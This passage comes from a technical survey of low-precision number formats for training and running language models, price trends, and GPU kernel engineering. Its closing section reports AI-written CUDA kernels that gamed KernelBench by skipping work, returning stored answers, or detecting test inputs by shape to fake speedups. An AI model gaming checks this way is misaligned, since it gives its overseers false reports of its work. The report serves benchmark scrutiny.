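Kim and colleagues added two constant error terms, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, to the scaling law from *Quartet*. They tested the new law on 375 runs, with models of up to 910 million parameters. It predicted the losses of held-out runs with a mean squared error 1.6 to 11 times smaller than the original law's. Leaving out the forward-pass constant tripled the prediction error, while leaving out the backward-pass constant raised it by only 9%.

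If they are right, 4-bit training suits small budgets better than large ones. As the budget grows, the other parts of the loss shrink while the error from 4-bit training stays constant, so it eventually outweighs the speed gain. Assuming NVFP4 is 3 times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues find that the forward pass should switch to 8 bits at about 10^20 FLOP and the backward pass by about 5 × 10^22. Frontier runs now use thousands of times more compute than that.

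But the second switching point is about 250 times beyond their largest run, and results from larger models so far suggest the opposite. In Nvidia's NVFP4 models, the gap to BF16 shrank by more than half as the models grew, which is roughly what a fixed loss of parameters would produce. The test of the largest model was indirect and may understate the gap, so it does not rule out a small constant error.

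Theory gives another reason to doubt that such a floor is unavoidable. Wang and Mahoney (2026) proved in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* that a simple two-layer network's error can fall towards zero at a fixed low precision if the network and the training time grow together and the final model is averaged over training. Their proof assumes stochastic rounding, whose errors cancel on average, and leaves the trained weights unrounded. By contrast, the cycle that Kim and colleagues describe depends on rounding a weight the same way every time. But large language models cannot simply switch to stochastic rounding in the forward pass, because Nvidia's test model diverged when its weights or activations were rounded this way.

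Accuracy also depends on which pass uses the shorter format. In a model with 430 million parameters, Kim and colleagues found that NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.9% to 1.2% when used only in the forward pass, and by 0.3% to 0.7% when used only in the backward pass. They therefore recommend switching the backward pass, which contains two-thirds of the arithmetic, to 4 bits first. This advice assumes that both passes speed up equally. In *Quartet II*, most of the time-consuming conversions are in the backward pass, so the forward pass comes much closer to the full speedup of the multiplication itself. Kim's ranking is sound for accuracy, but on current chips conversions take up part of the time that a 4-bit backward pass would otherwise save.

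### What 1-bit models show

The most extreme results only appear to contradict these limits. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares three models whose weights each take up nearly 8 gigabytes of memory. In the 1-bit and 4-bit models, an algorithm fits the available values to the distribution of the weights, and each block of 64 weights has its own scaling factor.

| Test | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
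|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models both clearly outperform the 16-bit model, and the 1-bit model is slightly ahead of the 4-bit one. The scaling law that Maskey and colleagues fitted to smaller models explains this small gap, since it gives the 4-bit model an effective size of 8.7 billion parameters and the 1-bit model 9.7 billion, compared with 4.0 billion for the 16-bit model.

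But this saves only memory. Maskey and colleagues rounded only the weights and did the multiplications in 16 bits, so training was no faster than in BF16. On the same amount of text, the 31-billion-parameter model takes nearly eight times as much compute to train as the 4-billion one, but its effective size is less than two and a half times as large. This gives 1-bit weights a training-compute multiplier of about 0.3.

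Rounding activations as well as weights to 1 bit is much more harmful (Panferov and colleagues measured 0.02). Even when only the weights are rounded, results depend on the method. In *pQuant* (2026), earlier designs with 1-bit and three-valued weights performed clearly worse than a 16-bit model at 1.3 billion parameters, but a 1-bit model with some 8-bit branches nearly matched it.

The estimates of the best precision therefore differ mainly because the studies rounded different things and counted different costs.

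| Study | What it rounded | Largest model | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations, keys and values; forward pass; integers | 1.7 billion | 7–8 bits for training compute |
| Panferov and colleagues | Weights and activations; forward pass; mostly integers | 0.8 billion | About 4 bits for running cost |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | One input of each multiplication; both passes; floating point | 70 billion, as a check | 4–8 bits for training compute |
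| Kim and colleagues | Weights, activations and gradients; both passes; NVFP4 and MXFP8 | 0.9 billion | 4 bits for small budgets, 8 for large ones |
| Maskey and colleagues | Weights only; forward pass; fitted values | 31 billion | 1 bit for memory |

### Four halvings

Precision can be halved four times from 16 bits, to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Under Amdahl's law, each halving saves less time than the last, while the accuracy penalty grows. The table assumes that multiplication takes 70% of the time at 16 bits, that its speed doubles with every halving and that conversions take no time. The values of e come from Panferov and colleagues.

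| Step | Multiplication's share of time before the step | r, relative to 16 bits | e | r × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 70% | 1.54 | 1.02 | 1.57 |
| 8 to 4 bits | 54% | 2.11 | 0.70 | 1.47 |
| 4 to 2 bits | 37% | 2.58 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 1 bit | 23% | 2.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

On these figures, 8 bits is best, with 4 bits close behind. But 4 bits is better if multiplication takes more than 77% of the time, as it may in very large models. At 90%, the multipliers are 1.85 for 8 bits and 2.15 for 4 bits. In both cases, 2 bits does worse. The true multipliers for 4 bits could be lower, because this value of e leaves out rounding in the backward pass, or higher, because newer recipes and larger models seem to lose less accuracy.

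The hardware gains also shrink as precision falls. Multiplying two mantissas takes 64 single-bit products in BF16 but only 4 in E2M1, so below 4 bits there is little of the multiplier left to remove. Scaling factors also take up a growing share of memory. If each number needs half a bit for them, as in NVFP4, a 1-bit format takes 1.5 bits per number, and switching to it from a 16-bit format cuts memory use by a factor of less than 11 instead of 16.

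These figures describe today's methods, and methods have changed quickly. The fraction of parameters kept at 4 bits rose from 0.19 to 0.70 between two papers published within months of each other. If researchers raised the fraction at 2 bits (e) from 0.16 to 0.70, the multiplier in the table would rise from 0.41 to 1.81 and 2 bits would become the best choice. If better kernels also halved the time spent outside matrix multiplication, 2-bit training with that e would be 2.5 times as efficient as 16-bit training with the same kernels, compared with 1.8 times for 4 bits.

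Chips could also be designed to use fewer bits for the numbers that tolerate rounding best. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, the best precision fell to 2 bits, because weights tolerate rounding better than activations. A chip that quickly multiplied 2-bit weights by 8-bit activations could take advantage of this, but according to Kumar and colleagues, modern GPUs require both inputs to have the same precision.

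This is a good reason not to treat 4 bits as a permanent floor, but redesign cannot continue the trend for long. If multiplication took 70% of the time at 16 bits, even a perfect 2-bit format with no loss of accuracy would be only 1.23 times as fast as a perfect 4-bit one, and no format could make training more than 3.33 times as fast as it is in BF16. Maskey and colleagues point out that new hardware formats are also expensive and slow to develop. Their own 1-bit format instead runs in software on existing chips, which expand the weights to 16 bits before multiplying them.

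## Lower precision when models are run

A low-precision format can make a trained model much faster to run even if it doesn't speed up training. When a model answers a single user, the chip has to read all the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. For each token, the chip also reads the KV cache, which holds the attention keys and values for all earlier tokens. Storing the weights and the cache in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chip has to read.

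### Memory and speed for a 70-billion-parameter model

For one user, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache)

Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers for every token of context. At 16 bits per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token. Together, two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory and can read 6.7 trillion bytes per second. The table gives their upper limit with a context of 32,000 tokens, assuming the weights and the cache use the same format.

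| Format | Weights | KV cache | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 140 GB | 10.5 GB | 45 |
| FP8 | 70 GB | 5.2 GB | 89 |
| NVFP4 (4.5 bits with scaling factors) | 39 GB | 2.9 GB | 158 |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the two chips have to exchange results in every layer. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but it can read 4-bit weights and expand them.

Shorter numbers also leave room for more users. Suppose each user has a context of 8,000 tokens. In BF16, the weights leave 20 gigabytes free on the two chips, enough for 7 users. In FP8, they leave 90 gigabytes and each user's cache is half as large, so 68 users fit. In both cases the chips read nearly all their memory at each step, so every user gets up to about 42 tokens per second. FP8 fits almost ten times as many users only because the BF16 model barely fits on two chips. Four H100s could serve the same 68 users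 in BF16, so FP8 halves the number of chips needed per user.

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many users a stock of chips can serve, because running models depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

With enough users, arithmetic limits speed again. Ignoring the cache, an H100 running in BF16 reaches that point when about 300 users share each reading of the weights. If only the weights are in NVFP4 and the multiplications stay in BF16, the number falls to about 80, and beyond 300 users the 4-bit weights add no speed. Rounding only the weights therefore suits a lightly loaded server, but a busy one also needs activations in the short format to use the faster arithmetic.

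### Rounding a finished model or training it for fewer bits

Developers can produce a low-precision model with the least compute by converting the weights after training, which is called post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights during training, so they can adapt to the values available. It still multiplies in high precision, so it saves no training compute. Kumar and colleagues describe the usual practice as trying post-training quantization first and turning to quantization-aware training if the model gets too much worse. DeepSeek-V4's additional training with 4-bit expert weights is a recent example of quantization-aware training.

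Besides their law for low-precision training, Kumar and colleagues fitted one for rounding afterwards. They trained models in BF16 and then rounded the weights with GPTQ, a widely used conversion method. The loss rose by

added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × exp(−P/γ)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding; C, a, b and γ are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the added loss, and two other conversion methods gave similar results.

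The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues explain this the way the Tencent team explains its own law, by saying that more training text packs more information into each weight. In the most heavily trained of Kumar and colleagues' small models, further training made the rounded version worse, although the original kept improving.

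Post-training quantization does the most harm to the small models that developers train for longest, even though the purpose of that training is to make them cheap to run. But the damage grows only as a power of the amount of training data, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. A fixed number of extra bits therefore offsets each tenfold increase in data, and a model that degrades badly at 3 or 4 bits may lose almost nothing at 8.

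The experiments used models with at most 220 million parameters, so the law's constants may not hold for larger models. It is also unclear how to apply the law to a mixture of experts. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses per token, but only 47 for each parameter it contains.

### More attempts in reinforcement learning

Running a model is also a large part of training it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and software scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. With common methods, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers fail.

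Cheaper tokens allow longer answers or more of them. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 56% with 16. Faster generation can therefore make it possible to train models on harder problems.

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which generation took about 80% of each step when training had to wait for it to finish. At that share, making generation 1.3 times as fast makes the whole step 1.23 times as fast, which is almost as much as if the rest of the step took no time. In the example above, the developer could make about 10 attempts instead of 8 in the same time, raising the chance of at least one success from 34% to 40%.

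Qiu's team at Nvidia measured how much FP8 sped up generation on H100s, with answers of up to 20,000 tokens. Generation was 10–20% faster for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 30–50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The team attributes the larger gain partly to the fact that FP8 weights take up less memory, which lets the chips work on more answers at once.

The gain for a complete step can be much smaller. On Blackwell chips, *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* reports 24% less generation time for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but only 10.7% less time per step. If the other parts of the step took as long as before, generation had taken up about 45% of the step's time, well below 80%. With a dense model and short answers, MXFP8 made each step 5% slower. It added a fixed amount of time to every batch that the training software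 processed, mostly because the chip had to wait for instructions from the server's ordinary processor. In the dense setting, the faster arithmetic made up for this delay only above about 4,500 tokens per batch.

### When the generating model differs from the trained one

Low-precision generation also creates an error that pretraining does not have. The calculation of each update assumes that the model in training wrote the answers, but an 8-bit copy wrote them, and it gives slightly different probabilities to each token. Qiu and colleagues correct for this by giving each token a weight:

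weight = the lesser of 2 and (probability in the trained model / probability in the generating model)

If the 8-bit copy gave a token a probability of 10% and the 16-bit model gives it 12%, the weight is 1.2. The cap of 2 stops a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update. The 8-billion-parameter model became noticeably less accurate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without these weights, but closely followed the BF16 run with them. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also send a token to a different expert, and Qiu and colleagues found that keeping the router in BF16 removes most of that extra mismatch.

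Developers can also use the same 8-bit format for both generation and training. On Blackwell, with training in MXFP8, the KL divergence between the generation and training probabilities was 16% lower when the generator used the same rounded weights than when it used BF16. Using BF16 for both made the divergence lower still, by a factor of 2.5 to 10. Sharing a format is not enough if the scaling factors differ. With the mixture of experts, an FP8 pipeline that rounded the weights differently for generation and training had twice the mismatch.

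These runs lasted at most 60 steps. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that typically appeared only after 100 steps. When both generation and training used FP8, the models began to produce garbled text. It became more common as training continued, even though garbled answers usually score badly and training should have made them rarer.

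The cause was a safety limit in many reinforcement learning methods, which compare a token's probability with its value before the update. When an answer has scored badly, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens, but stops once the ratio of the new probability to the old one reaches 0.8. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.100 before and 0.085 now. The ratio is 0.85, so training should continue. If rounding changes them to 0.103 and 0.082, the ratio is 0.796 and training stops too early. Each probability is off by less than 4%, but the errors combine in the ratio. In the experiments, taking the ratio increased the relative error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9.

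Chen's team solved most of the problem by running the model in BF16 every 20 steps and adjusting the limits to match. The table shows the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics tests.

| Training format | Generation format | Score | Score with adjusted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 57.6 | – |
| BF16 | FP8 | 58.2 | – |
| FP8, one scaling factor per tensor | FP8 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
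| FP8, one per row | FP8 | 47.0 | 56.5 |
| FP8, one per block | FP8 | 54.1 | 58.6 |

Generating in FP8 did no visible harm here as long as training stayed in BF16. It may have harmed a 14-billion-parameter model, whose AIME 2024 score fell from 50.9 to 47.4, though that test has only 30 problems. Adjusting the limits raised the score of the fully 8-bit version of this model to 47.9 at best, still below the BF16 score.

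The most accurate method was again not the fastest. Using one scaling factor per tensor made the training part up to 1.5 times as fast as in BF16, while block scaling made it only 10–20% faster. Neither figure includes the time for the BF16 checks.

Work on 4-bit reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. *QeRL* (2025) reports generation 1.0 to 2.0 times as fast as a 16-bit model's. According to *QUADS* (2026), QeRL rounds only the weights and multiplies in 16 bits, so it avoids the harder problem of rounding activations. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), models trained in NVFP4 earned about the same reward as a BF16 model, but they generated their answers in FP8 or BF16. The answers averaged only 400 to 500 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

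*miniTE* goes further and uses 4-bit weights and activations throughout. Long runs with a 30-billion-parameter model were stable, and the final benchmark scores were close to those with BF16. The developers had to align the calculations in the generation and training software, which differed even when both used the same weights and format.

### Falling prices and the share of precision

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen far faster than any of these speedups could explain. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on the science test GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

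Part of this fall reflects competition rather than technology. To reduce that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run, so their prices should stay close to costs. These prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. The researchers put the fall in hardware costs at 30% a year and attribute the rest, a roughly threefold yearly improvement, to better algorithms in a broad sense. The estimate depends heavily on which models they count. They left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. With all open-weight models included, prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year.

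Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, uses five tests of mathematics, science and games and finds a faster fall of 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. This cost 30 cents per question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. Prices fell fastest just after a performance level first became available, by 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, so shrinking profits may explain some of the early fall.

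Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year in 2025–2026, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The two results probably differ partly because Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers more than 3,000 models, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73.

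Developers and users have spent much of the saving on more computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though only a handful of models per test set a record. On GPQA Diamond, higher spending accounts for about half of the measured progress. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) expects this pattern to continue at OpenAI, as greater efficiency makes more uses worthwhile and so increases total use. Friar's examples of efficiency are a chip designed for running models and a model that needs fewer tokens to finish a task, neither of which depends on shorter numbers.

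None of these price studies estimates how much of the drop came from lower precision, and companies rarely publish the formats in which they run their models. Assuming that halving the bits at most halves the price gives a rough upper limit on precision's contribution. The 725-fold drop is about nine and a half halvings. A complete switch from 16 to 4 bits in that period would have supplied at most two of them, and fewer if the companies had already been using 8 bits. A price that falls 13-fold a year halves about 3.7 times a year, while going from 16 bits to 1 would provide at most four halvings in total.

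## How kernels and compilers get more from the same chip

Most researchers write training scripts in Python with PyTorch, a framework of ready-made operations for neural networks. One line of such a script might be

y = torch.relu(x @ W)

This line of code multiplies the activations x by the weight matrix W and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Several layers of software translate the line into instructions for an Nvidia chip.

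1. Python runs on the server's ordinary processor and passes the two operations to PyTorch one at a time.
2. PyTorch picks a kernel for each operation. For the multiplication, it uses one from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of tuned matrix kernels.
3. The processor launches the kernel on the chip. A compiler has already translated the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia chips, and from there into machine code for one type of chip.
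4. The kernel divides the output matrix into tiles and spreads them over the chip's streaming multiprocessors, of which a B200 has 148. Each one copies the parts of x and W it needs from main memory into its own small, fast memory.
5. The tensor cores multiply these parts, and the kernel writes the finished tile to main memory.

The choice of kernel can matter more than the choice of chip. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) reports results for multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 BF16 matrices on a B200. cuBLAS reached 1,672 trillion FLOP/s, while a simple kernel that didn't use the tensor cores reached 7.7 trillion.

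### Where the time goes

At the cuBLAS speed, this multiplication takes 0.66 milliseconds. ReLU does about 16,000 times less arithmetic, but it must read 134 megabytes from main memory and write 134 megabytes back. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a memory speed of 6.5 trillion bytes per second on a B200. At that speed, the reading and writing take 0.04 milliseconds, or 6% as long as the multiplication.

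Fusion avoids this overhead by combining several operations in one kernel. A fused kernel applies ReLU to each tile before the tile leaves the multiprocessor, so the data makes no extra trip to main memory. Programmers can write fused kernels by hand, or PyTorch's compiler can generate them from ordinary Python code.

Fusion also reduces the number of kernels the processor has to launch. A launch takes a few microseconds, which hardly matters before a long multiplication. But in a small model, the chip may finish each kernel before the next one is ready. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed 664,000 tokens per second, and the largest, with 6 billion, processed 45,000. By the 6ND formula, those speeds are roughly 16% and 41% of the chips' peak. The developers attribute the smallest model's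 low utilization mainly to overhead.

In large runs, chips also wait for data from each other. Software can hide much of this delay by sending data while the chips calculate something else. Reddi modelled Llama 3's training on 16,384 H100s and estimated that communication and idle time between groups of chips reduced throughput by only about 7%. If that is right, most of the throughput lost in that run was lost inside individual chips. Mixture-of-experts models usually lose more throughput to communication.

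### FlashAttention

Attention is the best-known example of how much a kernel can gain by accessing memory less often. For each token, attention scores the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. A text of N tokens has N × N scores. With 32,768 tokens, the scores of a single attention head (one of many that run in parallel) take up 2.1 gigabytes in BF16, while a multiprocessor's fast memory holds about 0.0002 gigabytes.

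The standard method therefore writes the scores to main memory, reads them for the softmax, writes the weights and reads those for the averaging. That moves at least 8 bytes per score. If each token has 128 numbers per head, the two matrix multiplications take 512 FLOP per score, or 64 FLOP per byte moved. A B200 moving 6.5 trillion bytes per second could do at most about 420 trillion FLOP/s, 19% of its BF16 peak.

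FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the scores on the chip. It loads a tile of the text, goes through the other tokens block by block, and fuses all the steps into one kernel. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which is unknown until the last block. FlashAttention solves this by keeping three running values for each token: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values (O). For each new block with scores s and values v, it calculates

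m_new = the larger of m and the largest s

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

Suppose the first block has scores 2 and 1 with values 10 and 20, and the second has a score of 3 with a value of 30. After the first block, m is 2, ℓ is 1.368 and O is 17.36. The second block raises m to 3, so the kernel multiplies both totals by e^−1, or 0.368, before adding the new terms. This gives ℓ = 1.503 and O = 36.39. The result is O/ℓ, or 24.2, the same as a softmax over all three scores at once would give.

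Apart from rounding, the method gives the same answer as standard attention. It does more arithmetic in training, because the backward pass recalculates the scores instead of reading them from memory. But it was still 2 to 3 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention at the time, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). On an H100, Yadav and colleagues measured 262 trillion FLOP/s for FlashAttention-2 and 17 trillion for unfused attention on texts of 4,096 tokens. That ratio probably overstates the benefit of fusion, since the unfused code ran much slower than memory speed allowed.

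### New kernels for each generation of chips

FlashAttention-3 reached 740 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, or 75% of the chip's peak, according to a handbook by Modular, the company behind Mojo. But it does not run on the B200, because it uses matrix instructions specific to Hopper chips. FlashAttention-2 does run on the B200, but Yadav and colleagues measured at most 422 trillion FLOP/s, or 19% of that chip's peak.

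*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the attention kernel for Blackwell and reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the chip's peak. Attention ran 2.2 times as fast as with FlashAttention-3 on the H100, and the chip's peak was 2.3 times as high, so utilization stayed about level. Without the redesign, developers would have lost most of the benefit of the faster chip.

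The old design no longer works well because the parts of the chip have sped up at different rates. Blackwell's tensor cores do twice as many operations per clock cycle as Hopper's, but its special units for computing exponentials, which softmax needs, are no faster. The table shows how many cycles a multiprocessor takes for a tile of 256 by 128 scores, based on speeds from Zadouri and colleagues.

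| Work | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Blackwell Ultra (B300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Exponentials | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

On the H100, a kernel could calculate the exponentials for one tile while the tensor cores worked on another, with time to spare. On the B200, the two tasks take equally long, so any delay in the exponentials holds up the tensor cores. FlashAttention-4 calculates some of the exponentials with polynomials on the chip's general arithmetic units and skips the rescaling by e^(m − m_new) when the maximum has barely changed.

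The B300's exponential units are twice as fast, so the polynomials help less there. Its 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200's, but a 4-bit attention kernel in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) ran slightly slower on the B300 with the longest texts (2,945 against 2,998 trillion FLOP/s). The number of multiprocessors also matters. The GB200 in that study had 152 and the B300 had 148, so a kernel set up for 152 needed a second round on the B300 that left nearly all the multiprocessors idle. Recompiling the kernel for the B300 fixed this.

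A kernel that has already been adapted to its chip may have little speed left to gain. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reached 1,787 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 79% of the chip's peak. In one profile of the kernel, the tensor cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would make it less than 4% faster at the same clock speed.

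On average, their kernels were 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. But they were 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. They were also less accurate, with a largest relative error of 1.5% in one set of gradients, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4.

### CUDA, Triton and CUDA Tile

Programming languages for kernels differ mainly in how much of the chip they expose. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips in C++, gives the programmer control over almost everything. Triton, from OpenAI, uses Python syntax and works with tiles, while the compiler manages the individual threads. CUDA Tile, which Nvidia introduced in late 2025, also uses Python and hides more of the hardware than Triton does. Yadav and colleagues wrote the same BF16 matrix multiplication in all three and compared its speed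 with cuBLAS.

| | CUDA | Triton | CUDA Tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the programmer controls | Threads, registers, on-chip memory, synchronization | Tile sizes, memory addresses, scheduling hints | Which tiles to load, multiply and store |
| Lines of code | 123 | 53 | 22 |
| Share of cuBLAS speed, H100 | 21–26% | 76–98% | Does not run |
| Share of cuBLAS speed, B200 | 12–13% | 62–70% | 52–63% |

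The CUDA version was the longest and slowest of the three. It used a simple interface to the tensor cores, and matching the best libraries in CUDA takes far more work. More control lets experts write faster kernels, but it gives other programmers more ways to make mistakes. Triton reached a smaller fraction of cuBLAS's speed on the B200 than on the H100, which suggests that compilers also need time to catch up with new hardware.

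CUDA Tile did best in attention, where a 60-line kernel reached 1,007 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, 2.5 times the speed of FlashAttention-2. But FlashAttention-2 was already outdated on that chip, and Stashuk and colleagues measured 1,244 trillion FLOP/s for FlashAttention-4 at the same text length. CUDA Tile therefore reached about 81% of the best hand-tuned speed, though the two tests used different numbers of attention heads. On a Blackwell workstation chip, the same CUDA Tile kernel was only about half as fast as FlashAttention-2.

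Cui and colleagues compared Triton and CUDA Tile on 45 operations common in AI models. On a B200, Triton kernels were on average 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch, and CUDA Tile kernels were 1.58 times as fast. PyTorch was faster than Triton on 9 operations and faster than CUDA Tile on 12. Trying many tile sizes and other settings sped up the kernels in both languages, but they often still ran well below the hardware limit.

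The fastest attention kernels also use Python syntax, but with low-level control. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, a language embedded in Python that gives programmers as much access to the chip as Nvidia's C++ tools do. FlashAttention-4's forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, so programmers can test changes faster. Stashuk and colleagues used an extension of Triton that adds control over registers and synchronization. Python syntax therefore doesn't have to make kernels slower, and Mojo also depends on this.

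### Utilization in large training runs

Faster kernels have not raised the utilization of large training runs over time. The table gives published utilization figures as a share of each chip's 16-bit peak. The PaLM figure comes from Reddi and the LLaMA figure from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

| Model | Chips | Utilization | Trillion FLOP/s per chip |
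|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 49% | 154 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| Beam, 501 billion, mixture of experts (2026) | 6,144 B300 | 18% | 405 |

From PaLM to Beam, the peak speed per chip rose about eightfold and the delivered speed about threefold. Beam's design and its many restarts explain part of the difference. Smaller runs with simpler models still deliver a high share of their chips' peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, reached 56% in a run on H100s.

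Utilization does not always fall on newer chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports training a model of DeepSeek-V3's design at 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip on H100s in FP8, 1,048 trillion on GB200s and 1,233 trillion on GB300s. The GB300 trained the model 3.4 times as fast as the H100, although its peak BF16 speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Nvidia credits better software, more memory bandwidth and the chip's built-in support for MXFP8.

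In practice, software can't reach 100% of a chip's specified peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* cites a maximum of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication alone on an H100, about 80% of the peak, and the best cuBLAS result on a B200 was 74%. Better software could therefore at most double the speed of a run at 40% of peak, and the gain would be smaller in practice because a model also has to do work other than matrix multiplication.

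Some reported figures are also wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared the utilization that training software reported with readings from the chips' counters. For one job, the software reported 24.5% when the counters showed 15.6%, because it counted every layer as if it contained both attention and a dense network. After a correction, the software reported about 18% for similar jobs on 1,536 chips, close to the counter readings. Another error, in how the software counted the work of experts in mixture-of-experts models, had inflated the FLOP count about threefold.

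Mixture-of-experts models probably have the most to gain from better kernels, since standard kernels handle their small multiplications inefficiently. With the kernels in *SonicMoE* (2025), 64 H100s trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 billion tokens a day, compared with 225 billion for 96 H100s using an older set of kernels. Each chip therefore processed about 1.4 times as many tokens with the new kernels, a larger gain than most measured speedups from FP8.

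### Kernels written by AI

Writing a fast kernel can take an expert weeks, so researchers have tried to get AI models to do it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used test. In each of its 250 tasks, the model has to write a faster version of some PyTorch code, ranging from a single operation to a whole network. The test runs both versions on random inputs, checks that the outputs match and compares the running times.

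The first models did poorly partly because they had few chances to improve their code. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), the AI evaluation organization METR let OpenAI's o3-mini make 300 attempts per task, building on its fastest earlier solutions. The average speedup was 1.81 times, compared with 1.05 for the best of the original results. The average rose to 2.01 when METR took the best solution to each task from any of the models it tested.

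These averages count every failure as a speedup of 1, since a user would presumably keep the original code. That code was plain, untuned PyTorch, and the tasks covered only running models on a single chip. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new requirements. METR concluded that AI-written kernels were most useful for small projects that could not afford an engineer, since the cost of optimizing a task paid off after about 27 hours of use on an H100.

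### Speedups that came from the test

Some of the largest reported speedups were not real. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, some by 50 times or more. Its researchers later found that kernels could pass KernelBench's checks while skipping required work or returning stored answers, which produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when the affected tasks were removed.

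*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. The kernel recognized the test input by its shape and returned it without computing anything, for a reported speedup of 374 times.

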